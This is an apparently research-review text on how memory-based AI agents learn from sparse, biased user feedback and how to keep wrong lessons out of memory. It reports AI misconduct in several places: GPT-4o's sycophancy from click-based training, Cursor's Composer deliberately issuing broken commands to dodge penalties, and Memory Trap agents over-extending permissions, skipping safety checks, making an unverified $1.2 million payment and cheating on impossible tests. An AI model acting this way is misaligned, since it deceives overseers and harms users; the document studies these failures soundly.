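A correction is the most informative of these, but even an accurate one may apply only to the user who made it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The original recipe may have been fine. A language model classified only 47.9% of real complaints from chat logs as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. An agent that serves many people therefore has to decide whether to store a correction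 for one user or for all of them.

Users can also misjudge the answer itself. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that a developer may be happy with code that contains a subtle error, or annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. How often users misjudge answers is largely unknown, because studies of real users tend to measure how often they react, not how often they are right. Measuring that would require someone to check the answers independently.

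### How often users react

Nam and colleagues studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, or about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. They expressed reactions more often in their messages, where a language model detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. The model's labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. It initially mistook many pasted error messages for frustration, so the researchers had to separate these from the developers' own words.

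By contrast, *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of ChatGPT in which likes outnumbered dislikes by 86 to 14. It also cites earlier research in which about 6.5% of users clicked such buttons. The products and their users differ, but an agent that counts clicks could rate its own work much higher than one that reads messages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Claude's answers, adds that people may be more likely to rate answers that were especially helpful or especially bad.

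Feedback is common under a broader definition. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted a message as feedback if it praised the last answer, pointed out a mistake, corrected it, rephrased the request or asked for something missing. They labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with a free chatbot, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, where people were comparing models, 43 of 74 did. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set with known feedback, which probably inflates that figure. Most of the feedback was negative.

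Both counts leave out people who gave up after one answer. About a third of the conversations in Google's data contained only one message from the user.

Finding the feedback automatically was harder. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, although even the human annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as feedback.

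Some praise also rewards the wrong behaviour. In both datasets, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users sometimes praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, or praised it to encourage it to go further. An agent that stores praised attempts as good examples would store those answers too.

### Does the feedback help?

Liu and colleagues called user feedback a noisy learning signal partly because training models on it gave mixed results. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites. On WildChat data, showing the stronger model the complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. It lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions.

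*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* disputes that verdict. In its experiments, models tried to improve real answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. When only the version written with the complaint resolved the issue, a language-model judge preferred that version 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore underestimate the value of feedback.

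The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The later one shows that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about, while the earlier one tested whether complaints improved answers to other questions, which is the improvement a learning agent needs. The later paper's repair rates on real conversations are also rough, because the judge that decided whether a revision had resolved the issue agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations.

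### What silence does to the count

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 800. Users react to 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures, and every reaction is accurate. The agent receives 16 positive reactions and 20 negative ones. An estimate of its success rate based only on these reactions would be 44%, but the true rate is 80%.

| What the agent assumes about the 964 tasks without a reaction | Estimated success rate |
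|---|---|
| Nothing; it ignores them | 44% |
| All were successes | 98% |
| All were failures | 1.6% |

An agent that treats silence as approval accepts 180 of its 200 failures, a leniency of 90%. If it stores every attempt that drew no complaint, 18% of its entries will be wrong, hardly better than the 20% if it stored everything. If it stores only the attempts users praised, none of its entries will be wrong, but it will keep just 16 of its 800 successes.

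Now suppose the agent improves and fails at only 100 tasks. It receives 18 positive and 10 negative reactions, so its apparent success rate rises to 64%. Suppose instead it still fails at 200 tasks but describes its work so convincingly that users mistake half of the failures for successes. Users react to those 100 tasks as they do to real successes, so the agent again receives 18 positive and 10 negative reactions. The reactions cannot show whether the agent has fixed half of its failures or hidden them.

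If the agent knew that users react to 2% of successes and 10% of failures, it could calculate from the 16 positive and 20 negative reactions that there were 800 successes (16 / 0.02) and 200 failures (20 / 0.10). But 500 successes with a reaction rate of 3.2% and 500 failures with a rate of 4% would produce the same number of each reaction.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, state the problem formally. Let Y be 1 if an answer is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, and let R be 1 if the user reacts. The average of the reactions estimates

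E[Y | R = 1]

while the system's true quality is E[Y]. The two differ whenever users react to good and bad answers at different rates.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic and started with rough estimates of the reaction rates was off by 4 to 13 points. Similar models without those estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get the estimates from their rating logs. But a log only records counts of ratings, which also depend on how often the system succeeded, so a small sample of independently checked tasks would be a safer source.

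They also cite a deployed system whose raw ratings implied 34% quality, while the corrected figure was 83%. Even a perfect correction of this kind would not show which unrated attempts failed, so it would be of little use for deciding what to store.

### Simulated users who know the answer

StreamBench reduces the user to a bit that is always correct, but two later benchmarks simulate users in more detail.

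In most of MemoryBench's tasks, a language model, usually Qwen3-32B, plays the user. It sees the correct answer or the grading criteria and writes a critique of the agent's response. For questions about long dialogues, a program compares the response with the answer key and chooses a ready-made reaction. The benchmark can also simulate clicks, such as likes and dislikes. It gives each response a satisfaction score from 1 to 10 and converts the score into a probability for each kind of click, so that about 6.5% of responses receive a click. A response that scores 9 has a 7.7% chance of a like and a 0.02% chance of a dislike. For a score of 3, the chances are 0.01% and 13.7%. These clicks are about as rare as real ones, but they almost never contradict the score.

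The main experiments used only written critiques, with one conversation for every training task, so the feedback was neither rare nor uninformed. Still, three dedicated memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, did not consistently beat a plain search through past conversations on held-out tasks. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, the underlying model did better with no memory than with any of the memory systems. Ai and colleagues suggest that the dedicated systems store feedback about past work as just another fact, rather than treating it as evidence about how to do a task.

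Annotators could not reliably tell the simulated critiques from critiques written by people. But the human writers also had the grading criteria, so the test is evidence that the simulated critiques are worded realistically, not that users know what a correct answer looks like.

In *StreamMemBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can use a correction on a later task. They extracted 7,760 facts about six people, such as their plans or preferences, from week-long recordings those people had made with wearable devices. For each fact, they wrote two different requests that an agent could answer well only if it used the fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user and had access to the fact. If the agent's first answer did not use the fact, the user supplied it, and the agent tried again. The agent then saved the conversation and received the second request.

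The table shows results for some of the eight systems, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

| Memory system | First request answered well | Correction used immediately | Second request answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 34.9% | 84.6% | 65.0% |
| MemoryOS | 23.9% | 80.2% | 62.0% |
| Plain search of the recordings | 28.0% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| Mem0 | 35.0% | 72.3% | 41.0% |
| MemOS | 2.9% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

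The agents usually applied a correction while it was still in context, but many failed to apply it later. MemOS often saved the right fact but did not retrieve it for the second request.

Liu and colleagues ran 160 cases with and without saving the conversation to measure how much saving it helped. It raised success on the second request from 27.5% to 40.6%, and from 19.5% to 35.0% after a correction. So even when an accurate user had stated exactly the missing fact and the agent had saved it, the agent failed to use it on the next related request about two times in three.

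### Ratings and accepted edits in deployed products

The best-documented commercial examples changed model weights rather than a memory store. They are still useful here because they show what users' reactions reward.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal, together with several other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

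OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive user results. Those results relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI also noted that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

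Coding assistants can use a more practical signal, which is whether the developer accepts the suggested code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a developer's next edit. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

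0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly when to show nothing, which is useful to developers but different from writing better code.

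Whether a suggestion is recorded as accepted also depends on how the product treats a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer does not press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who spends 15 seconds checking a good suggestion would teach the model that it was bad. Developers can also accept a suggestion that later turns out to be wrong. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how much accepted text developers keep, as well as how often they accept suggestions.

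Cursor tracks whether edits made by Composer, its coding agent, stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on such signals increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The model also found ways to avoid penalties. When a task looked too hard, it sometimes deliberately issued a broken command, because the training process discarded such attempts. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed how it calculated the reward.

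Users' reactions are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress with them. Even a large batch cannot average out a preference that most users share, such as a liking for flattery. A memory store is even less protected, because an agent may write a lesson after a single reaction. However, a person can read and delete a stored lesson, which nobody can do with a change spread across billions of weights.

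Cursor has also built Bugbot, which learns through stored text. It reviews proposed changes to software and comments on possible bugs. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot turns downvotes, developers' replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules, and activates a rule only after more evidence accumulates. Human reviewers' comments are especially useful because they can reveal bugs that Bugbot missed, which reactions to Bugbot's own comments cannot do.

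More than 110,000 software projects had turned the feature on, and together they had produced about 44,000 rules, so at least half of the projects had no rule, perhaps because usable reactions are so rare. Zhao does not report how much the rules help. Developers were fixing 78% of the bugs Bugbot reported, up from 52%, but Zhao attributes that increase to earlier improvements that Cursor had tested itself.

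### When limited approval becomes a general rule

A user can approve of the right thing and still teach an agent something dangerous. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it the note in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where it should have asked the user or run a check before acting. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

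Of the 599 notes examined, 93% gave a broader permission than the user had given. According to one, written for future sessions, the user did not want to confirm actions, "e.g., deletions", and the agent should just proceed. Similarly, when the user said to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the instruction to that task.

The researchers tested two other kinds of harmless interaction. In one, users asked for kindness after a painful event or complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. In the other, the agent correctly updated outdated software tests and later faced tasks where it should have left the tests alone.

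| Earlier interaction | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With the agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for small chores | Acts without a necessary check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| User waives confirmation for small chores | Acts without a necessary check | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |
| User asks for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
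| User complains about uncritical feedback | Claims to find flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent updates outdated tests | Cheats on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Agent updates outdated tests | Cheats on impossible coding tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Fable 5, the strongest model tested, resisted the cheating notes but was affected by some of the others. When given notes from users who had complained about uncritical feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without those notes.

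The agents may have stopped asking questions because they were doing as they were told, since "you don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a lasting preference. But this doesn't explain why they also skipped safety checks that they could have run without disturbing anyone, which no user had asked them to do.

The experiments probably overstate how often this happens in practice. Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to expose the problem. They also loaded the memory automatically, whereas a real system might not retrieve a note about deleting files during a payment task. Most of the models they tested were Anthropic's.

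Agents usually acted more safely with full transcripts of the earlier sessions than with notes. On tasks with a single action to approve, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. On tasks where the agent had to carry out a batch of approved decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts were about as dangerous as notes. Keeping the original wording therefore helped in many cases, but agents reading it could still apply a narrow permission too widely.

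The agents in *The Memory Trap* treated permission for one chore as permission for a whole category. GPT-6-Luna made the opposite mistake in CLR-Bench, where it recorded individual corrections without inferring the category they belonged to. The feedback was correct in both experiments, but the agents misjudged how broadly it applied.

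## Ways to keep wrong lessons out of memory

Developers can decide what an agent does with a doubtful lesson, even though they cannot make users react more often or more accurately. The agent can check the lesson against evidence that its own model did not produce, test it before storing it, have other models review it, or use it once and discard it. Some of these methods work without correct answers, while others still need them, sometimes at a different stage.

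### What makes a checker useful

Asadolahi and colleagues set two conditions for a checker that corrects the grades in a memory store. Its scores must track the truth, and its errors must not match the errors already in the grades.

Both conditions follow from a short calculation. Let b be the error in a stored grade, and write the checker's error as βb + η. Here β (beta) measures how strongly the checker repeats the grade's error, and η (eta) is the rest of its error, which is unrelated to b. If the agent moves each grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's score, the remaining error is

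(1 − α)b + α(βb + η)

With the best choice of α, the correction removes this share of the variance in the grades' errors:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

where v is the variance of η divided by the variance of b. Suppose v is 1. A checker that repeats none of the grade's error (β = 0) removes 50% of the variance. One with β = 0.5 removes 20%, and one with β = 0.8 removes only 4%. If β is 1 or more, every correction makes the grades worse. Independence alone is not enough either, because a checker with β = 0 but very large random errors (v = 9) removes only 10%.

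Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. The correlation between the grades and the truth was 0.22 at first. Corrections from GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, and corrections from a verifier that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81. Haiku had accepted 144 of the answers, but only 15 of those were correct. The verifier lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 and left all 15 correct ones unchanged. Lowering 123 of the 144 grades at random would have lowered about 13 of the correct ones.

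Adjusting all grades by one general rule cannot replace such a checker, because a right answer and a wrong answer that both received a grade of 1 would still have the same grade afterwards.

A developer can confirm that a checker meets the two conditions only by comparing its results with known answers on a sample. Once the checker has passed, the agent can use it on tasks without known answers.

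### How often the checker has to be right

A checker that only flags suspicious entries will sometimes flag good ones. Let ρ (rho) be its precision, the share of flagged entries that are really wrong. Let g be the benefit of demoting a wrong memory and h the harm of demoting a good one. The expected effect of acting on a flag is

ρg − (1 − ρ)h

This is positive when ρ(g + h) is greater than h, so the precision has to exceed

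ρ* = h / (g + h)

Suppose that demoting a wrong memory gains 2 points and demoting a good one loses 6, perhaps because good examples are rare. Acting on a checker's flags then helps only if its precision is above 6/8, or 0.75. Over 100 flags, a checker with a precision of 0.9 gains 90 × 2 points and loses 10 × 6, for a net gain of 120. One with a precision of 0.6 gains 60 × 2 and loses 40 × 6, for a net loss of 120, so the agent would do better to ignore it.

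The threshold does not depend on how many wrong entries the checker misses. A checker that finds a quarter of the wrong entries can still help if most of the entries it flags are wrong, although the wrong entries it misses stay in the store.

### LUCID's checks on database queries

LUCID, the method that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, applies this to their database agent. A program runs each query twice, with a limit of 30 seconds, and checks, as already described, for failed or inconsistent runs, unexpectedly empty results, and names that do not appear in the question. The last check would catch an agent that retrieves an old query about schools in one county and leaves that county's name in a query about another, even though the new query runs normally and returns a plausible number.

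When a check fails, LUCID changes the stored grade from 1 to 0. It does not change the entry's text, so the agent can still read the query as an example of what not to do. The checks need no extra model calls.

On BIRD, the agent answered 56.9% of the questions correctly with LUCID, 54.0% with uncorrected grades and 52.4% without memory. Memory therefore raised accuracy by 4.5 points with LUCID's correction and by 1.6 without it. LUCID beat uncorrected grades by 1.9 points with one order of questions and by 3.9 with another, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

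The flags had a precision of 0.90, meaning that 90% of flagged entries were wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries. Asadolahi and colleagues compare this precision with a threshold of 0.5, which assumes that demoting a good memory does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good. They did not measure either effect, but a precision of 0.90 would be too low only if the harm were more than nine times the benefit.

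They suggest similar checks for other kinds of work but did not test them. A program could confirm that a research agent's citations exist and support its claims, that code compiles, that the units in a calculation agree, or that repeating a request to an online service gives the same result.

Such checks are harder to find when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, as with FiNER's financial categories. Another example is a refund that company policy forbids, because the payment goes through normally. To catch it, a checker has to know the policy and see what happened to the customer's account.

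### Evaluators that the agent designs for itself

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, the agent's own model writes the judges before deployment, and these judges have both kinds of information. The model works from the company's policy, descriptions of the tools, and three sample requests without answers. For each new task, it also lists the request's requirements, quotes a supporting passage for each, and drops any that the public material does not support.

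The judges also receive the results of queries on the final records, so they can see that an agent issued a gift card when the customer had asked for a refund to a credit card, regardless of what the agent's closing message claimed. The written policy and the state of the records are outside evidence, but the agent's own model still interprets them.

The evidence that this improves retries is stronger than the evidence that it improves memory. The full system scored 89.5% across the customer-service settings and AppWorld combined. Removing the second attempt lowered the score in all five repeats, by an average of 7.8 points. Removing the memory lowered it by an average of 6.4 points, but the agent did better without memory in two of the five repeats.

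One reason may be how the system rates its lessons. It counts how often success or failure followed each lesson's use, so a useless lesson can get credit for attempts that succeeded for other reasons, as in a memory-reward trap.

The method was also less useful where the environment already gave good feedback. On AppWorld, where agents run code and see the results, the method scored 86.4% in a separate comparison, four to five points below two versions of ACE.

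The method uses considerable compute, although the paper gives no total. The judges are so strict that they sent between 56% and 100% of tasks to a second attempt, depending on the setting, and each attempt needs several calls to the judges.

Of the ten expert verdicts in each setting, six were used to propose changes to the judges and four to decide whether to accept those changes. The adjusted system scored 2.0 points higher overall, but the adjustment probably didn't cause the gain, since most of it came from AppWorld, where the verdicts had led to no changes. More likely explanations are chance or the use of one fixed set of judges instead of a new set for each repeat.

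### Testing a lesson before storing it

A lesson can be right for the task it came from and wrong for others. Testing it on other tasks can reveal this before the agent relies on it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose such a test, which they call falsification-gated self-evolution.

The agent writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect this should have, and how a program can verify that effect. It then adopts the lesson temporarily and attempts three groups of tasks:

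- 8 tasks on which the lesson should help
- 16 tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, such as similar-looking cases where the lesson does not apply
- 16 tasks that the agent could already solve

The agent stores the lesson only if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the second group, and lowers the score on the third by no more than 1 point. With 16 tasks in the second group, a single failure exceeds the 5% limit. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of case, the agent may narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again. The agent stops using a stored lesson if it later causes too many failures.

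In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough on similar tasks to qualify but did harm elsewhere. These 101 lessons failed on 23% of the tasks designed to expose overgeneralisation. An agent that tested lessons only on similar tasks would have stored them too.

Overall, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when Tang and colleagues left out the second group of tasks. The next table shows how changes to the test affected the agent's success.

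| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 39.8% | 78.8% | 72.4% |
| Without the tasks already solved | 38.2% | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Without the tasks that expose overgeneralisation | 37.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |
| Full test, but a language model gives the verdicts | 36.7% | 74.1% | 68.1% |

Replacing the verifying programs with a language-model judge hurt performance more than leaving out either group of tasks, so the method depends more on accurate verdicts than on either group.

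Passing the test is also limited evidence that a lesson is reliable. If a lesson fails on none of 16 randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 tasks without a failure. However, the tasks in the second group are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower.

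Testing one lesson can take 80 attempts, because the agent tries 40 tasks both with and without it. The agent may propose three lessons after a single task, which brings the total to 240. These extra attempts complicate comparisons with other methods. Tang and colleagues report 78.8% on AppWorld against 68.2% for ACE with the same model, but their agent had many more verified attempts to draw on.

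### A second reader

Reviewing a lesson critically takes much less work than testing it. Zhu and colleagues propose a review method called Execute-Distill-Verify, which works without anyone supplying a correct answer. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts, proposes lessons and states when each applies. The first two models then review each lesson separately, using the task's rules, the records of all four attempts and the feedback from the tools. The system stores a lesson only if both approve.

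Human annotators found that 5% of the retail lessons they checked were self-confirmation traps, compared with 22% for direct self-reflection and 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that also compares four attempts but uses a single model.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the review stage by itself on a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct.

| Which lessons the system stores | Wrong lessons accepted | Correct lessons accepted | Share of the store that is correct |
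|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Those the first reviewer approves | 40% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Those the second reviewer approves | 32% | 88% | 91.7% |
| Those both approve | 12% | 82% | 96.5% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 68% | 68% | 80.0% |

The two reviewers' mistakes seem to have been nearly independent. One accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would accept about 13% of them. Both accepted 12%. Panels of language models usually do much worse than independence would predict. These reviewers saw tool feedback and several attempts, which may have made them rely less on the models' prior beliefs. The match could also be chance, since the sample may have been small. The percentages fit a set of only 125 lessons, in which case both reviewers accepted just 3 of the 25 wrong ones.

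On held-out customer-service tasks, the agent averaged 85.1%, compared with 76.4% without memory and 81.1% with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank. Most of this improvement probably came from stages before the review. On retail tasks that the agent had already practised, Zhu and colleagues added the stages one at a time:

| How the agent built its memory | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 82.2% |
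| Four attempts by one model | 84.9% |
| Four attempts by two models | 85.9% |
| The same, with a separate model writing the lessons | 87.1% |
| The same, with both reviews | 88.6% |

Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens as direct self-reflection. The agent later used 21% fewer tokens per task than it did without memory, so the savings could make up for the extra tokens if the agent handles enough similar tasks.

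The reviewers read the evidence but do not test the lesson. They also made the attempts themselves, so if both misread the rules in the same way, they may repeat the mistake when they review.

### When agreement favours a mistake

When two reviewers agree on a lesson, they have at least looked at the evidence for it. Some systems use a simpler consistency check, which admits a new entry only if it agrees with the majority. Chen and colleagues added such a check to the append-only store in which they tracked a single fact.

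When few of the first records were false, the check either helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When nine of the first ten were false, it helped none of them, and the store ended up about 99% false. Without the check, an agent that read mostly false records sometimes still gave the true answer, and a few such answers could shift the store toward true records. The check rejected those answers because they disagreed with the majority. It preserves whatever the store already contains, so it is useful only if most of those records are true.

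Labelling each record with its source did not fix a mostly false store either. Such labels can help only if a record's source is related to whether it is true, and records the agent wrote itself were not reliably better or worse than the others.

Execute-Distill-Verify is less exposed to this problem because its reviewers compare a lesson with attempts and rules, not with other stored lessons. But the models can read earlier lessons while they attempt new tasks, so a wrong lesson could still influence all four attempts and both reviews.

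Falsification-gated self-evolution avoids the problem as long as its verdicts are accurate. If a deployed agent mistakenly listed failed tasks as "already solved", a correct lesson would appear to make it fail those tasks, and the agent would reject the lesson.

### Verified facts help most at the start

If a developer can get only a few verified answers, their timing matters. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the agent's answers with verified ones over 150 steps, at the beginning, at regular intervals or at the end. Nine of the first ten records in memory were false. The table shows how many runs ended with mostly false records in memory, compared with 47% of runs without verified answers.

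| Verified facts | Added first | Added evenly | Added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 5 verified facts at the start cut failures by more than half, while adding 45 at the end did no better than adding none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so one run changes it by about 7 percentage points. A larger experiment, with 15 facts and 220 runs per schedule, also found better results when the facts came at the start than at the end.

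Part of the explanation is dilution. Adding 15 true records to a store of 10, 9 of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (9 out of 25). If the store has first grown to 145 records and is still 90% false, adding 15 true records lowers the false share only to about 82%. Early facts also change what the agent reads next, and therefore what it writes.

These results apply to a store that never deletes anything and retrieves records at random, but they still suggest that an expert who can check only ten attempts should check the first ten. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory* tried something similar with ACE, giving it ten graded attempts per setting before deployment. ACE's average score rose from 81.2% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment did not test giving ACE the same graded attempts later.

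### Rules that last for one task

Anti-Persistence, a method from Wang and colleagues, limits how long a wrong lesson can last. The agent permanently stores its attempts and their outcomes but no general rules. For each new task, it retrieves similar attempts and uses them in one of four ways. It can read them as they are, extract actions to imitate from the successes, write a plan from the successes, or write warnings from the failures. After the task, it deletes any guidance it wrote.

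The agent chooses among the four based on which worked best on similar past tasks. A bonus encourages it to try options it has rarely used, and a small penalty discourages extra model calls.

Across three models and three benchmarks, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% on held-out tasks, compared with 53.5% for stored attempts alone and 49.3% for stored attempts combined with permanent rules. It also used the fewest model calls of the memory designs that Wang and colleagues compared, partly because the agent often reads old attempts directly.

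Some of the advantage depends on tuning one setting, which controls how quickly the agent discounts older results when it chooses among the four options. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, the agent scored 96.0% at the value Wang and colleagues chose and 87.3% to 90.0% at the three others they tried. A version that kept its rules scored 92.7%, so for this model the setting mattered more than deleting rules.

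Faulty rules can still return through the stored attempts they influenced. The method also requires a record of which attempts succeeded, which the benchmarks supplied in the experiments. If the agent relied on a lenient judge instead, it would choose failed attempts that the judge had passed as examples to imitate, and write a new bad rule from them each time. Nobody has yet measured how much of the method's advantage would remain with such a judge.

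### Which methods do without correct answers

| Method | Verdicts it needs in use | Other evidence it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | None | Output that a program can check | Running each query twice |
| Self-designed evaluators | None | A written policy and readable records | Judges' calls and many second attempts |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | None | Task rules and feedback from tools | Four attempts per task and two reviews |
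| Falsification-gated self-evolution | Accurate verdicts on 40 test tasks per lesson | A supply of suitable test tasks | Up to 80 attempts per lesson |
| Early verified facts | A few correct answers | None | An expert's time at the start |
| Anti-Persistence | The outcome of every stored attempt | None | Storing and rereading long attempts |

The first three methods improved agents without using correct answers, but all three depend on evidence from outside the model. A developer also needs some correct answers to test whether the methods work in a new setting. Asadolahi and colleagues could report a precision of 0.90 only because BIRD has an answer key, and Zhu and colleagues needed human annotators to count the traps.

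Two of the other three methods change where or when correct answers are needed. Falsification-gated self-evolution needs them for a set of test tasks instead of the agent's everyday tasks, which is a real advantage if a company can build a simulated version of its work and check the results automatically. Early verified facts require them in the first days of deployment. Anti-Persistence still needs a correct verdict on each attempt and only limits how long the agent's conclusions last.

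Changing how the agent stores a lesson does not remove the need for a verdict on whether it succeeded or failed. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) turns lessons into small add-ons to the model's weights, but only after a verified failure. SkillDiff needs no verdicts, but it only helps an agent follow what an expert has already written.

None of these methods helps much with a task like labelling financial items, where a wrong answer causes no visible error and a second model probably has the same gaps in its knowledge. For such tasks, the developer has to pay for some correct answers, and the early ones will probably help the most.

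## Testing learning agents under the feedback they will meet

A developer deciding whether to pay for correct answers needs to know how much the agent would learn without them. Published scores rarely show this, because most come from agents that learned from a single kind of feedback. The developer can test it directly by having the same agent practise on the same tasks several times, changing only the feedback, and comparing what it learns each time.

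### One agent and one set of tasks

Every run starts with the same model and learning method and an empty memory store. After practice, the researchers freeze the store and give the agent held-out tasks without feedback. They also use the answer key to score every practice attempt, but show the agent those scores only where the design calls for it.

| Condition | What the agent receives during practice | Compare with | What the difference measures |
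|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing carries over between tasks | | |
| Ground-truth feedback | Execution signals and a correct verdict on every attempt | No memory | The clean gain |
| Execution signals only | Error messages, outputs and similar evidence | Ground-truth feedback | What the answer key adds to the environment's own evidence |
| Self-judgement | Execution signals and the model's own verdict | Execution signals only | Whether the agent's verdicts help or mislead it |
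| Sparse user verdicts | Execution signals and correct verdicts on a few attempts | Ground-truth feedback | The cost of missing verdicts |
| Sparse, partly wrong verdicts | The same, with some verdicts reversed | Sparse user verdicts | The cost of mistaken verdicts |

Every learning condition includes execution signals, because otherwise two things would change at once between conditions. The simulated users should also react more often to some outcomes than to others, as real users do.

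One more run can separate the effect of how often a judge is wrong from the effect of which attempts it misjudges. Suppose self-judgement has a leniency of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.9. A program can match both rates by reversing correct verdicts at random. If the agent learns less from its own verdicts than from the program's, this is probably because it keeps misjudging the same kinds of task.

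### Ruling out retries, placebos and exploits

Extra attempts alone can raise an agent's score, so a gain over the agent without memory does not prove that the agent learned anything. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded on 64.3% of its attempts at WebArena tasks but completed 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. A learning method that uses several attempts per task should therefore beat plain retries under the same feedback. The feedback needs to be the same because an agent can benefit from eight tries only if something identifies the successful one.

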